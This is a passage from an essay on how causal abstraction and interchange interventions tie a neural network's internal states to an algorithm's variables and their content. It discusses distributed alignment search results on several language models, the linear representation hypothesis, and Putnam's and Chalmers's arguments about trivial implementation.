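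For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the network without intervention has first-layer activity (0, 0, 0, 1), second-layer activity (0, 1, 0, 1) and output 0.01, which means "no". If we hold u₃ and u₄ at (0, 0), the whole second layer becomes 0, the output is 0 and the answer changes to "yes". This final state translates to B1, B2 and C all equal to 1. If we instead give the circuit the same input and hold B2 at 1, B1 is 1 because the shapes match, so C is 1, which agrees with the translated state.

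Everything after the first layer depends on u₁ and u₂ only through p, and on u₃ and u₄ only through their sum, q. The table covers every combination of p and q that an input can produce, and for each one the network gives the same output as the circuit's final gate. The test therefore succeeds for all sixteen inputs, whether we intervene on B1, on B2 or on both.

No input ever makes u₃ and u₄ both equal to 1. If we forced them to (1, 1), they would be equal, so our rule would read B2 as 1, "the faces match". But q would be 2, and the network would behave as if the faces differed. Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid this problem by defining the translation only for values that some real input produces. Interchange interventions always stay within this limit because they take their values from other runs. But an abstraction defined this way doesn't predict the effects of more extreme edits, such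 as those in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment on Claude.

### Grouping units into variables

In this example, each variable of the algorithm has a separate group of units. Geiger, Harding and Icard call such an abstraction *constructive*. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that we can always build such a grouping by leaving out some units, merging others into single variables, and then merging some of those variables' values. For the hand-built network, we leave out the second layer, merge u₃ with u₄, and treat (0, 1) and (1, 0) as the same value.

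That last step discards information. The state (0, 1) occurs only when the second face is smiling and the first isn't, whereas B2 = 0 means only that the faces differ. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues connect this kind of merging to an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. Similarly, replacing (0, 1) with (1, 0) changes nothing later in the network. The network has the information about which face is smiling but doesn't use it after the first layer.

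The second-layer unit v₄ shows why it matters which units we group. It equals 1 exactly when the faces differ, so a probe could read B2 from it without error. But v₄ does not play B2's causal role. If it did, changing v₄ from 1 to 0 on the input (1, 1, 0, 1) would turn "no" into "yes". Instead, the output rises from 0.01 to 1 and the answer remains "no", because v₂ still registers the difference between the faces.

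Interchange intervention accuracy measures such failures. It is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If we draw both the input and the source of the new value at random from the sixteen possibilities, the group of u₃ and u₄ scores 100%, while v₄ alone scores 62.5%. That is only 12.5 points above the 50% we would score by changing nothing, since the new value of B2 is the same as the old one half of the time.

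### How B2's content passes to two units

On Geiger, Harding and Icard's view, u₃ and u₄ together inherit B2's content because together they have the causes and effects that B2 has in the algorithm. Given that x₃ and x₄ already represent the faces, u₃ and u₄ together represent whether the faces match. They also meet Harding's criteria, because their joint state carries this information, the output depends on it, and it can misrepresent the faces. If we hold the joint state at (0, 0) when the faces differ, it represents them as matching and the network gives the wrong answer.

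Neither unit has this content by itself. Suppose the first face smiles and the second frowns, so the two units have the values (1, 0). Setting u₄ to 0, the value it would have if the faces matched, changes nothing because it is already 0, but changing B2 from 0 to 1 should reverse the answer.

However, u₄ may have a content of its own. A more detailed algorithm could include a variable for "the second face smiles and the first does not" and would also fit the network. The two contents are compatible, because one belongs to a single unit and the other to a pair. A network can therefore implement several algorithms at once without any trickery, and an algorithm at a different level of detail may pick out other causal variables that are just as real.

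The extra detail can also settle whether B2 means "the faces match" or "an even number of faces are smiling", which the algorithm leaves open. Suppose we add surprise as a third expression and code it as 2. A frown and a surprised face then put u₃ and u₄ at (0, 2). The network treats the faces as different even though an even number of them (zero) are smiling, so u₃ and u₄ track matching. They did so before the network was given any surprised faces, because this follows from how the units subtract. The causal role that fixes the content therefore includes what the units would do with new inputs, which we can't learn from the three-gate circuit alone.

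### Recoding and the definition of implementation

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own units. We may have to recode their activity to find the variables, as with the tiny network and its 20-degree rotation. Unlike merging values, this recoding loses no information.

Intervening on a recoded variable is less direct. Changing the tiny network's copy of x₁ alters both h₁ and h₂, and their new values depend on the other coordinate's value at the time. We are therefore replacing the rules for both units with new rules that depend on the old ones, rather than holding any unit at a fixed value.

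"Replacing rules" could cover almost anything, so Geiger, Harding and Icard require the replacements to behave like ordinary interventions. If two of them target different variables, the order in which we perform them must not matter. If both target the same variable, the result must be the same as performing only the later one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give the example of fixing one digit of a number. We can set the tens digit to 7 and the units digit to 3 in either order, and if we then set the tens digit to 5, the 5 replaces the 7. Switching a value between 0 and 1 fails the second requirement, because doing it twice restores the original value.

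A system implements an algorithm if we can recode the system's states and then group the new variables so that the result is the algorithm. For the tiny network, we rotate the states and then treat each new coordinate as its own group. The hand-built network needs no recoding. Geiger, Harding and Icard first present this criterion as a necessary condition for implementation, under the slogan "No Computation without Abstraction". Later, they are inclined to accept it as a full, though minimal, analysis of implementation.

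The definition allows any reversible recoding. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, this lets every network that solves a task implement every algorithm for that task. Geiger, Harding and Icard's other example shows the problem on a small scale.

### A circuit with no part for B2

This circuit, which we can call the D-circuit, solves the same task with the same four inputs:

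| Variable | Rule |
|---|---|
| D1 | 1 if A1 and A2 are equal |
| D2 | the final answer, computed directly from A1, A2, A3 and A4 |
| C | a copy of D2 |

D1 correctly registers whether the shapes match, but nothing else in the circuit depends on it, so holding it at 0 or 1 has no effect on C. No variable registers whether the faces match.

Yet we can recode the D-circuit into the three-gate circuit by keeping D1 as B1 and replacing D2 with a new variable, B2, which is 1 when D1 and D2 are equal. The faces must match if the shapes match and the answer is "yes", or if the shapes differ and the answer is "no". These are the two cases in which D1 equals D2, so B2 is 1 exactly when the faces match. The recoding is reversible because comparing B1 with B2 gives back D2.

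Each intervention on the three-gate circuit then has a counterpart in the D-circuit:

| In the three-gate circuit | In the D-circuit |
|---|---|
| Hold B1 at 0 | Hold D1 at 0 and make D2 compute "A3 differs from A4" |
| Hold B1 at 1 | Hold D1 at 1 and make D2 compute "A3 equals A4" |
| Hold B2 at 0 | Leave D1 alone and make D2 compute "A1 differs from A2" |
| Hold B2 at 1 | Leave D1 alone and make D2 compute "A1 equals A2" |

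If the input is again two diamonds, a frown and a smile, and we hold B1 at 0, the three-gate circuit's answer becomes "yes", because the faces differ, which makes B2 0 and therefore equal to B1. In the D-circuit, the same intervention makes D2 compute whether A3 differs from A4. They differ, so the answer is also "yes". Holding B1 at 0 and B2 at 1, in either order, fixes D2 at 0. By the definition, the D-circuit therefore implements the three-gate algorithm.

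It is unclear what in the D-circuit represents the shapes as matching in the way that B1 does, because the obvious candidate is D1 = 1, and D1 has none of B1's effects. Shea has suggested that, in trained networks, a vehicle might be a set of points in the space of possible activity for a group of neurons. This fits the rotated network, where all the points with the same first coordinate lie on a line. Geiger, Harding and Icard think that it doesn't fit the D-circuit, and that we have to identify the vehicle through the operations in the table. When two diamonds come in, the circuit represents the shapes as matching in the sense that holding B1 at 1 would leave its behaviour unchanged, while holding B1 at 0 would reverse its answer.

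This stretches the notion of a vehicle too far. The needle of a fuel gauge is a physical thing whose position has causes and effects whether or not anyone tampers with it. An operation that nobody performs isn't a state of the circuit, and it can't be what gives C the right value. We could say instead that the vehicle is a joint state of D1 and D2, so that B2 = 1 corresponds to (0, 0) and (1, 1). That state is physical, but the final gate of the three-gate circuit compares B1 with B2, while C in the D-circuit only copies D2. The recoding adds the missing comparison. It compares D1 with D2 to create B2, and the supposed final gate then compares B2 with D1, which gives back D2. The two comparisons cancel out, so they don't show that the D-circuit performs either one.

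Cummins's rule that the system, not the interpretation, must do the work gives the right result here. It also explains why the rotated network is different. That network's output unit adds h₁ to h₂ and checks the total against a threshold, which combines the copies of x₁ and x₂ into an answer that neither intermediate unit contained. In the D-circuit, D2 already contains the answer, so nothing remains to be combined. The result depends on how D2 works inside. If D2 is built from three gates, one of which compares the faces, then that gate is a good vehicle, and a more detailed causal model would reveal it without any odd recoding. If D2 looks up the answer in a table with sixteen rows, no part of the circuit compares the faces.

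Geiger, Harding and Icard share the intuition that we shouldn't explain the D-circuit's success by saying that it represents whether the faces match, but they take the intuition to be about good explanations, not implementation. Their position is consistent, but it leaves the claim that causal role confers content with a counterintuitive consequence. If the D-circuit really implements the algorithm, and implementation is enough for a part to inherit content, then the circuit represents whether the faces match, even if saying so is unhelpful.

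A purely formal test might do better than intuition. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, study a similar recoding with two variables, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It replaces x₁ with y₁, which is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ, and keeps x₂ as y₂. Holding x₁ at 0 now means setting y₁ to whatever value y₂ has. The recoded system still matches the original causally, but x₁ and x₂ can't have separate groups, because recovering x₁ takes both new variables and recovering x₂ takes y₂. Zaghw and colleagues prove that the only recodings guaranteed to keep every grouping intact are those that recode each group internally and then, at most, move units to new positions.

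This theorem doesn't separate the suspicious recodings from those that reveal real variables. The rotation by 20 degrees revealed a real copy of x₁, but it also mixes variables from separate groups, so it falls in the same class as the suspicious recodings. The theorem gives the conditions under which a grouping we have already found will survive a change of coordinates, and it was not meant for choosing which coordinates to start from.

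### When a departure from the algorithm is an error

We can also adapt the hand-built network so that it makes an ordinary mistake, without any intervention. Suppose faces can now have ten expressions. Nine are coded as the whole numbers from 0 to 8, and the tenth, a smirk, is coded as 1.1, close to the smile's 1. Suppose u₃ and u₄ do not respond to differences smaller than 0.2. The network still correctly compares 98 of the 100 ordered pairs of expressions. But a smile and a smirk, in either order, leave u₃ and u₄ at (0, 0), the state that normally goes with matching faces. Given two diamonds, a smile and a smirk, the network outputs "yes" when it should output "no".

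Strictly, this network does not implement the three-gate algorithm, so we cannot use that algorithm to say that u₃ and u₄ misrepresent the smile and the smirk as the same expression. We would have to translate (0, 0) as B2 = 1 when both faces smile and as B2 = 0 when one of them smirks. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out, the abstraction fails for a grouping when a single state would need two translations. The algorithm that does fit sets B2 to 1 if the expressions are the same *or* if they are a smile and a smirk. On this reading, (0, 0) is accurate. The answer is still wrong for the task, but the error is in how the final step uses the representation, since it treats "same, or a smile and a smirk" as if it meant "same".

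In most sciences, we would accept the rival hypothesis. Buckner (2021) observes in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that if an electron failed to attract a positively charged particle, physicists would question their theory rather than say the electron had made a mistake. With representations, we often keep the simple hypothesis and attribute the error to the system. A person's concept of an apple remains a concept of apples even if she sometimes applies it to wax fruit. Most research on the internal workings of neural networks doesn't deal with misrepresentation, according to the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*. Geiger, Harding and Icard address it by appealing to simplicity and correction.

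#### Simplicity

The three-gate algorithm is simpler than its rival, and Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that simpler algorithms may generally predict more. Perfect fit also can't be the only standard. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out that a model with no internal structure, which links inputs straight to outputs, fits every network trivially. Adding structure creates more ways for the model to be wrong, so if we always chose the best fit, we would end up with a list of inputs and outputs and no intermediate representations.

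But what counts as simple depends on the vocabulary. The rival needs a clumsy exception for smiles and smirks when it is stated in terms of expressions. When it is stated in terms of the numbers that the network receives, it requires only that two codes differ by less than 0.2, which is hardly more complicated than requiring them to be equal. This is also exactly what the units compute. Someone who describes the network in terms of these numbers could reasonably find the rival more natural.

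Choosing the simplest algorithm also seems to make us attribute errors to a model where there are none. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a language model with twelve layers, to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, until it did so perfectly. They then tested whether particular layers contained a variable for each number or for a partial sum. In the first four layers, they could find X, Y and Z separately, and by the end they could find only the total. In between, X + Y fitted better than the other partial sums, probably because the model reads from left to right and has no access to Z when it processes Y. But the fit was imperfect, and the only variable that fitted perfectly at every layer was the total itself, which doesn't show the steps the model uses to reach it. If we insist that the model adds X and Y, then adds Z, we have to say that it sometimes misrepresents X + Y. Since it never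 gives a wrong answer, it is much more plausible that it sometimes computes the total in another way.

Pîslar and colleagues take this second option. They combine several algorithms and let the input determine which one applies. Inputs that none of the algorithms explains get no intermediate variables. Researchers can then choose between a stronger hypothesis, which covers more inputs, and a more accurate one. In the smirk case, researchers using this method would conclude that the network runs the three-gate algorithm on the other 98 pairs and leave the remaining two unexplained. That description is honest, but it doesn't give us misrepresentation either, because there is no B2 that could misrepresent a smile and a smirk if the algorithm does not apply to them.

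#### Correction

If something tends to push the network towards the three-gate algorithm, that algorithm can serve as an ideal that the network doesn't quite reach. Geiger, Harding and Icard take this suggestion from Buckner, who bases a theory of content on it. On his theory, a state represents whatever it would come to indicate better if error-correcting learning changed it in the animal's environment.

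Buckner's example is an animal that mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck. Having learned what ducks are like, it expects quacking and feathers. When these fail to appear, its brain registers the mismatch and adjusts the set of features that activate its "duck" state. Over time, such adjustments make the state respond less to decoys and more to ducks, so its content is "duck" even while decoys still fool the animal. Buckner argues that the brain can detect the error just by comparing its expectations with what it currently perceives. If it had to know what the state represents, the theory would be circular.

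This works better than simplicity. If we continue to train the network on correct answers, including the one for the smirk, u₃ and u₄ will come to respond to smaller differences until they separate a smirk from a smile. Further training would therefore make the state (0, 0) indicate matching faces, so by this standard it misrepresented the smirk. GPT-2's departures from "add X and Y first" are not errors by the same standard, because the model already gives the right answers and nothing pushes it towards that order. The theory also relies on how the system would change, not on its history. A role theorist can accept this, since it only widens the causal role to include learning. An accidental duplicate of the network would have the same contents if it were connected to the same learning process in the same surroundings.

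However, the wider role depends on more of the outside world. Buckner has in mind an animal that detects its own errors, whereas this network relies on a trainer for the correct answers. If the trainer can't tell a smirk from a smile, or never shows the network both at once, nothing will correct the network for treating them as the same, so by this standard it isn't making a mistake. Many networks also stop learning once they are in use. Buckner holds that if an agent can't improve even when it gets clear evidence of error, we shouldn't credit it with contents finer than the distinctions it can draw at its best. For a network whose weights are permanently fixed, that seems to favour the rival algorithm, on which (0, 0) means "the same, or a smile and a smirk".

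## Experiments that search trained networks for an algorithm's variables

The designers gave B2 two units of its own in the hand-built network, but the variables can be anywhere in a trained network. As Geiger, Harding and Icard recount, researchers learned in the 1980s that trained networks tend to spread each piece of information over many units and use each unit for several pieces at once.

This makes an algorithm's variables hard to find. Even without recoding, there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 units from a layer of 32. Geiger, Wu and colleagues could test roughly one choice a second, so trying them all would have taken about 19 years. Allowing rotations makes the number of choices infinite. Their solution, *distributed alignment search*, finds a rotation by gradient descent, the method of small, error-reducing changes that is also used to train the networks. It took about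 eight minutes per layer.

### How the search works

Suppose we want to find B2 in a network that has learned hierarchical equality.

1. We propose an algorithm, here the three-gate circuit, and choose a layer of the network and the number of coordinates that B2 may occupy.
2. We pick two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. The base might be two diamonds, a smile and a frown, for which the right answer is "no". The source might be any input with matching faces.
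3. We work out what the algorithm would answer for the base if B2 had its value from the source. In this case the answer is "yes".
4. We run the network on both inputs and rotate the layer's activity in each run. We then copy the chosen coordinates from the source into the base, rotate back, and let the base run continue.
5. We compare the network's answer with the algorithm's and adjust the rotation to bring them closer, without changing the network's weights. We repeat this with many pairs of inputs.

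If R is the rotation and P sets every coordinate except the chosen ones to zero, the fourth step replaces the layer's activity with

h_new = R⁻¹(R h_base − P R h_base + P R h_source)

In the two-unit network, copying the first rotated coordinate from the source (1, 1) to the base (0, 1) gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. Their sum, 1.88, is above the threshold of 1.8, so the network outputs "yes".

The last step is to fix the rotation and measure interchange intervention accuracy. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes measuring it on new interventions. Using new ones matters because the search was maximising the score on the old ones.

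### Results on hierarchical equality

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 16 or 32 units on the task. Each object was a list of random numbers, and the networks answered perfectly even for objects not in their training data. The researchers compared three algorithms that solve this version of the task. The first is the three-gate circuit. The second stores only whether the first pair matches, and the third stores only which object comes first. Both leave the rest of the computation to the final step.

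These are the scores for the network with 32 units per layer, when each variable could occupy 16 coordinates:

| What the algorithm stores | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 99% | 67% | 53% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 99% | 65% | 50% |
| Which object comes first | 49% | 55% | 52% |

Guessing would score about 50%. The first two rows are compatible, since a network that stores both comparisons also stores the first one. The third algorithm is a rival to these, and it fails in every layer. The comparisons are clearest in the first layer, probably because the network has begun to combine them into an answer by the second.

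The scores in the table come from the same pairs of inputs that trained the rotation. The rotation is unlikely to have memorised them, because there were 640,000 training cases and a rotation of 32 coordinates has only 496 adjustable numbers. In the smaller network, which reached 100%, the rotation has 120.

Without a rotation, the match was poor. The best blocks of neighbouring units scored 60% in the first layer, and the unrotated units closest to the learned rotation scored 73%. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so a scattered group might have scored higher than any block of neighbours. Still, these scores are far below the score with the rotation, and anyone who examined only these groups would have concluded that the network doesn't use the three-gate algorithm.

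Even with a perfect score, the chosen coordinates might contain the two objects rather than the result of comparing them. Swapping both faces at the input layer, before the network has compared anything, would also make the rest of the network behave exactly as if we had swapped B2. To test for this possibility, the researchers trained a second rotation inside the coordinates they had found for the first comparison, to look for the first object's identity. It scored 51%. The network seems to have kept whether the objects match and discarded which objects they were, at least as far as a linear search can detect.

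The same check gave a different result for BERT. The researchers trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, as when "taxi" becomes "car". Their algorithm had one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentence contains a negation, which reverses the answer. Both variables matched BERT's ninth layer with a score of 100%. But a second rotation found the identity of a single word inside the supposed entailment variable, with a score of up to 98%. The researchers concluded that BERT was storing the two words side by side. If so, the content of that state is closer to "taxi, car" than to "a taxi is a car", and a later part of BERT compares the words.

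The network's correct answers fit all three algorithms in the table, but the interventions show that its first layer contains a state with the same causes and effects as B2. This state depends on whether two objects match, and changing it changes the answer as the circuit predicts. Under both Shea's theory and the causal-role view, a trained network must contain a state like this for anything in it to have the content "the faces match".

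### Price comparisons and stories in language models

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion adjustable weights. They told Alpaca to say "yes" only if an amount lay within a certain range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars. It was right 85% of the time. They tested four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

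| What the algorithm stores | Best score | Score with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
| The mid-point of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| The range itself | 72% | about 60% |

The first two algorithms fit much better than the others. Wu and colleagues also extended the method to learn how many coordinates each variable needs, which turned out to be 5–10% of the 4,096 available. The variables were clearest around the tenth of Alpaca's 32 layers, shortly after the model had read the amount. Alpaca then seemed to copy them to the end of the prompt, where it produces its answer.

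Memorisation is a more serious worry here than in the small networks. A rotation of 4,096 coordinates has more than eight million adjustable numbers, and a search that flexible can find something to exploit even in an untrained network. So the researchers tested the rotations in new settings. A rotation trained on the price range 5.49–8.49 scored 94% on that range and 95% on the range 2.51–5.51. Scores fell only to 83% when the researchers added irrelevant text to the prompt or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". The search had evidently found something more general than particular prices or the word "yes".

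They also tried the two-limit algorithm on 1,000 examples that Alpaca got wrong, where it scored 71%. They suggest that Alpaca processes these examples the same way as the others and narrowly misses the right answer. If so, the errors would be occasional failures of one algorithm, which they must be for the causal-role view to count them as misrepresentations. But the score doesn't show whether the stored comparison was wrong or a later step misused it.

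Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, made the predictions more distinctive. They gave Llama-3-70B, a larger language model, short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one of them believes a container holds. In their proposed algorithm, the model first works out whether the answer is the first or second drink in the story, and only later retrieves the word.

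Suppose the original story mentions beer and then coffee, and the answer is "coffee". In the other story, the answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. If we copy the activity at the end of the other prompt into the original one, the model should answer "tea" if the activity contains the word, or "beer", the first drink in the original story, if it contains only the position.

Prakash and colleagues tested 80 such cases. When they copied the activity from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", and when they copied it from layers after 56, it answered "tea". This is strong evidence for the two steps, because "beer" is the right answer to neither question, and a swap that only damaged the model or carried over the other story's answer would not have produced it so reliably. The result also appeared when the researchers swapped all of the activity at that point in the prompt, so it did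 not depend on a trained rotation.

### The linear representation hypothesis

A rotation can isolate a variable only if the variable occupies a flat part of the activity space, such as a line or a plane. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks store their variables this way. Many other methods depend on it too. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) notes that principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders, two popular ways of breaking up a network's activity, measure each feature along a line.

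The main argument for linear recodings is still that later layers can easily use the information they reveal. Rotations also satisfy Cummins's rule that the system itself must do the computation, because a rotation, like a linear probe, cannot compare two faces. In the 16-unit network, using just one coordinate per comparison already gave a score of 88%.

Linear methods have also succeeded with arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and grammar, according to Geiger, Harding and Icard, who know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that has turned out to be non-linear. But this record is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers have mostly looked for linear variables.

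Much smaller networks provide a clear exception. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained networks to read a sequence of symbols and then repeat it. In the smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, the direction of the activity depended on the symbol and the magnitude on the symbol's place in the sequence.

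If each symbol is stored at, for example, a tenth of the size of the one before, the sequence "A, B" is stored as A + 0.1B and "A, A" as 1.1A. Both symbols in "A, A" lie along the same line, so no rotation can put the first in one set of coordinates and the second in another. Yet the network can use what it has stored, because it repeats the sequence correctly. Networks with 128 or more units did learn a separate flat subspace for each place in the sequence, perhaps because they had more room.

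Circular features are a milder exception. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. A single direction can't represent this arrangement, because the two ends of a line are far apart. But a circle lies in a plane, so a rotation can still isolate it with two coordinates. The finding is evidence against the idea that every variable has one direction, but it is consistent with the broader hypothesis about flat subspaces.

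Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied the space between the points on such a circle. They asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged its activity for each answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. The curves for days and months formed loops, while those for letters and ages were open.

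Next, they moved the model's activity from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's preferred answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, the preferred answer jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. Across the four tasks, the straight line took the model's outputs about 2.8 times as far from their normal range as the curve did.

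An interchange intervention would not have detected this difference, because it replaces one naturally occurring value with another, and the straight and curved paths have the same endpoints. A rotation could therefore score 100% for days of the week and still give us the wrong idea of how the model relates them. If part of what a state represents is that Tuesday is close to Wednesday, the curve matters to the state's content.

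Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the model's final answers, not intermediate variables like B2. We therefore don't know whether a language model's intermediate steps also depend on curves.

### Whether the search finds variables or confirms a guess

In one sense, these experiments can only confirm guesses. Researchers train the rotation on answers from the algorithm, so they can't search for B2 before thinking of it. Wu and colleagues accept that they could test only the algorithms they thought of, and that even an algorithm with a perfect score might not be the only correct one.

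But a guess about a network's variables can fail. No rotation made the first object's identity fit the equality network, and Alpaca did not seem to use the mid-point of the price range. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), rotations trained to find the carried digit in addition produced the predicted answer in only 1.6% and 12.5% of new problems for two versions of a model. When a guess succeeds, the search adds information that the guess lacked, such as the variable's layer and coordinates. This supports a modest version of the claim that an algorithm helps us find a network's variables. Researchers used the three-gate circuit to decide what to look for, and the search found it in a combination of units that they had no other reason to examine.

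A guess that is correct but incomplete is harder to detect. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question "Who loves pie?", a language model has to connect pie with Ann. Researchers usually thought that models do this by position, identifying pie as part of the second pair and retrieving the name from that pair. Experiments with two or three pairs supported this view, and the stories about drinks had only two characters.

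Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists and two more hypotheses. A model might instead find the answer by the name in the question, or it might use a direct pointer to the answer. They chose pairs of inputs for which each hypothesis predicts a different answer. In one pair, the first list is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. In the second list, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves. If we copy the activity at the end of the second prompt into the first, the position hypothesis predicts "jam", the name hypothesis predicts "ale", and the pointer hypothesis predicts "pie".

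With 20 groups of items, position accounted well for the model's answers only near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues then compared the probabilities that each algorithm predicted with the model's own, on a scale where 1 means they are identical. Position alone averaged 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every item as equally likely. A mixture of all three mechanisms, with weights fitted to the model's behaviour, averaged 0.95. They found similar mixtures in nine models.

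On the causal-role view, this changes what we should say the model's state represents. From short lists alone, we would have said that it represents a position in the list, but the longer lists show that it also carries the name in the question and a pointer to the answer. The earlier experiments found a real variable, but their short lists made the other two hard to detect.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) takes a rotation found by distributed alignment search and tries swaps between every pair of inputs in a sample, in both directions. It then sorts the inputs into groups within which nearly all the swaps work. The inputs left over show where the proposed algorithm fails.

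Another approach is to fit the recoding without using the interventions that will test it. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), researchers first fit a description of a network's activity that pairs each item in a sequence with its role in that sequence. They then use the description to edit the activity and check the results. In networks trained to manipulate sequences of letters, these edits had the predicted effect almost every time. This is stronger confirmation than a high score from distributed alignment search, because the description was not fitted to make the edits succeed. But the researchers still had to guess that the networks pair items with roles.

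## Proofs about what unrestricted mappings allow

The definition of implementation allows much more than rotations. It also accepts reversible recodings too complicated for anyone to use, which is a problem for the view that a state gets its content from its place in an algorithm. Philosophers first encountered this problem in an argument about whether a rock implements computations.

### The rock and the wall

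In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton without inputs. Such an automaton has a fixed number of states and a rule for which state follows which. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers reconstructs the argument and replies to it.

Suppose we watch a rock for five minutes. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings affect it like a clock. Let s₁ be the collection of exact states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the collection for the second minute, and so on. The five collections don't overlap, so we can group them however we like. Let *a* mean "s₁, s₃ or s₅" and let *b* mean "s₂ or s₄":

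| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rock's state | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ |
| Its group | a | b | a | b | a |
| The machine's state | A | B | A | B | A |

The rock's grouped states follow one another in exactly the same order as the states of an alternating machine. If implementation requires nothing more, the rock runs that machine. Different groupings would match the rock to different machines, so by the same standard it runs all of them. Putnam concluded that having a mind can't consist in running the right program. Shagrir notes that Putnam's argument would give a person and a rock the same functional organisation.

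Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, similarly claims that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. Searle offers no proof, and he thinks a tighter definition of computation could probably block the result. His main objection is that physics alone doesn't make anything a 0 or a 1, since someone has to treat a physical state as one or the other.

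The gate that computes AND on one reading and OR on another supports Searle up to a point. But both readings fit everything the gate does and would do, and neither makes it a word processor. Chalmers accepts that observers can choose among several true computational descriptions of a system. Whether a description is true is still an objective matter, and he thinks the description of the wall as a word processor is almost certainly false.

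### Counterfactuals and parts

Chalmers first replies that the rock's states merely happened to occur in the right order. A machine's rule also covers what would happen in other circumstances. If the machine were in state A, it would go to B, however it got into A. If someone had kicked the rock in the second minute, it might have gone into a state that belongs to neither group. A machine may also have states that it doesn't enter on a particular run, such as a C that leads to D. Putnam's grouping doesn't specify which states of the rock would count as C or what would follow them.

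This reply rules out the rock as Putnam describes it, but Chalmers shows that a small addition brings the problem back. Suppose the rock also contains a *clock*, which goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, which stays in whatever position someone leaves it in. We can then match the clock's sequence to one run of the machine when the dial is at 1, to another run when it is at 2, and so on until we have covered every state. All the required counterfactuals are now true. Chalmers's explanation is that machines without inputs are so simple that a clock and a dial can imitate any of them.

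Putnam's second result is about machines with inputs and outputs. He claimed that any system implements every automaton that gives the same outputs as it does for the same inputs. Chalmers again finds that the counterfactuals fail, and again finds an easy repair. The system needs a dial and an *input memory*, a part that ends up in a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. From the memory, we can work out which state the automaton would be in after those inputs and assign that state to the system.

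Suppose one device outputs 0 for every number it receives, while another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first device has a dial and an input memory, it implements the second device's program. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but accepts that it follows from the definition of implementation.

His solution is to require a match between parts as well as whole states. In what he calls a *combinatorial-state automaton*, each state is a list of values for separate components, and each component has its own rule. The three-gate circuit has this form. A physical system implements such an automaton only if each component corresponds to a distinct physical region and the regions affect one another as the rules require. A single memory is no longer enough, because we must be able to change one component without changing the others and still get the right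 results.

Even this doesn't exclude every false implementation. Each region could keep a record of what was in all the regions a moment earlier. With three regions, the records triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. No such system could exist, but Chalmers thinks a good definition should exclude it anyway. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each of the automaton's rules, though he doesn't work out the details. Brown argues that finite combinatorial automata without inputs have trivial implementations much like the ones Chalmers wanted to avoid.

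Others doubt that we can rely so heavily on counterfactuals. Bishop argues against Chalmers on this point in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. Chalmers himself mentions a puzzle from Tim Maudlin. Blocking a connection that a system isn't using changes what the system would do, but it is hard to see how this could change what the system is experiencing. The puzzle is less troubling for content than for consciousness, because we already rely on counterfactuals when we ask whether a network would have answered differently if a state had been different. Without them, we couldn't distinguish information that a system uses from information that it merely carries.

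### A theorem about neural networks

Causal abstraction seems to meet Chalmers's demands. It compares a system with an algorithm under interventions, and it requires each variable to have its own group of coordinates. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that these requirements exclude very little if the recoding can take any form. The theorem makes five assumptions:

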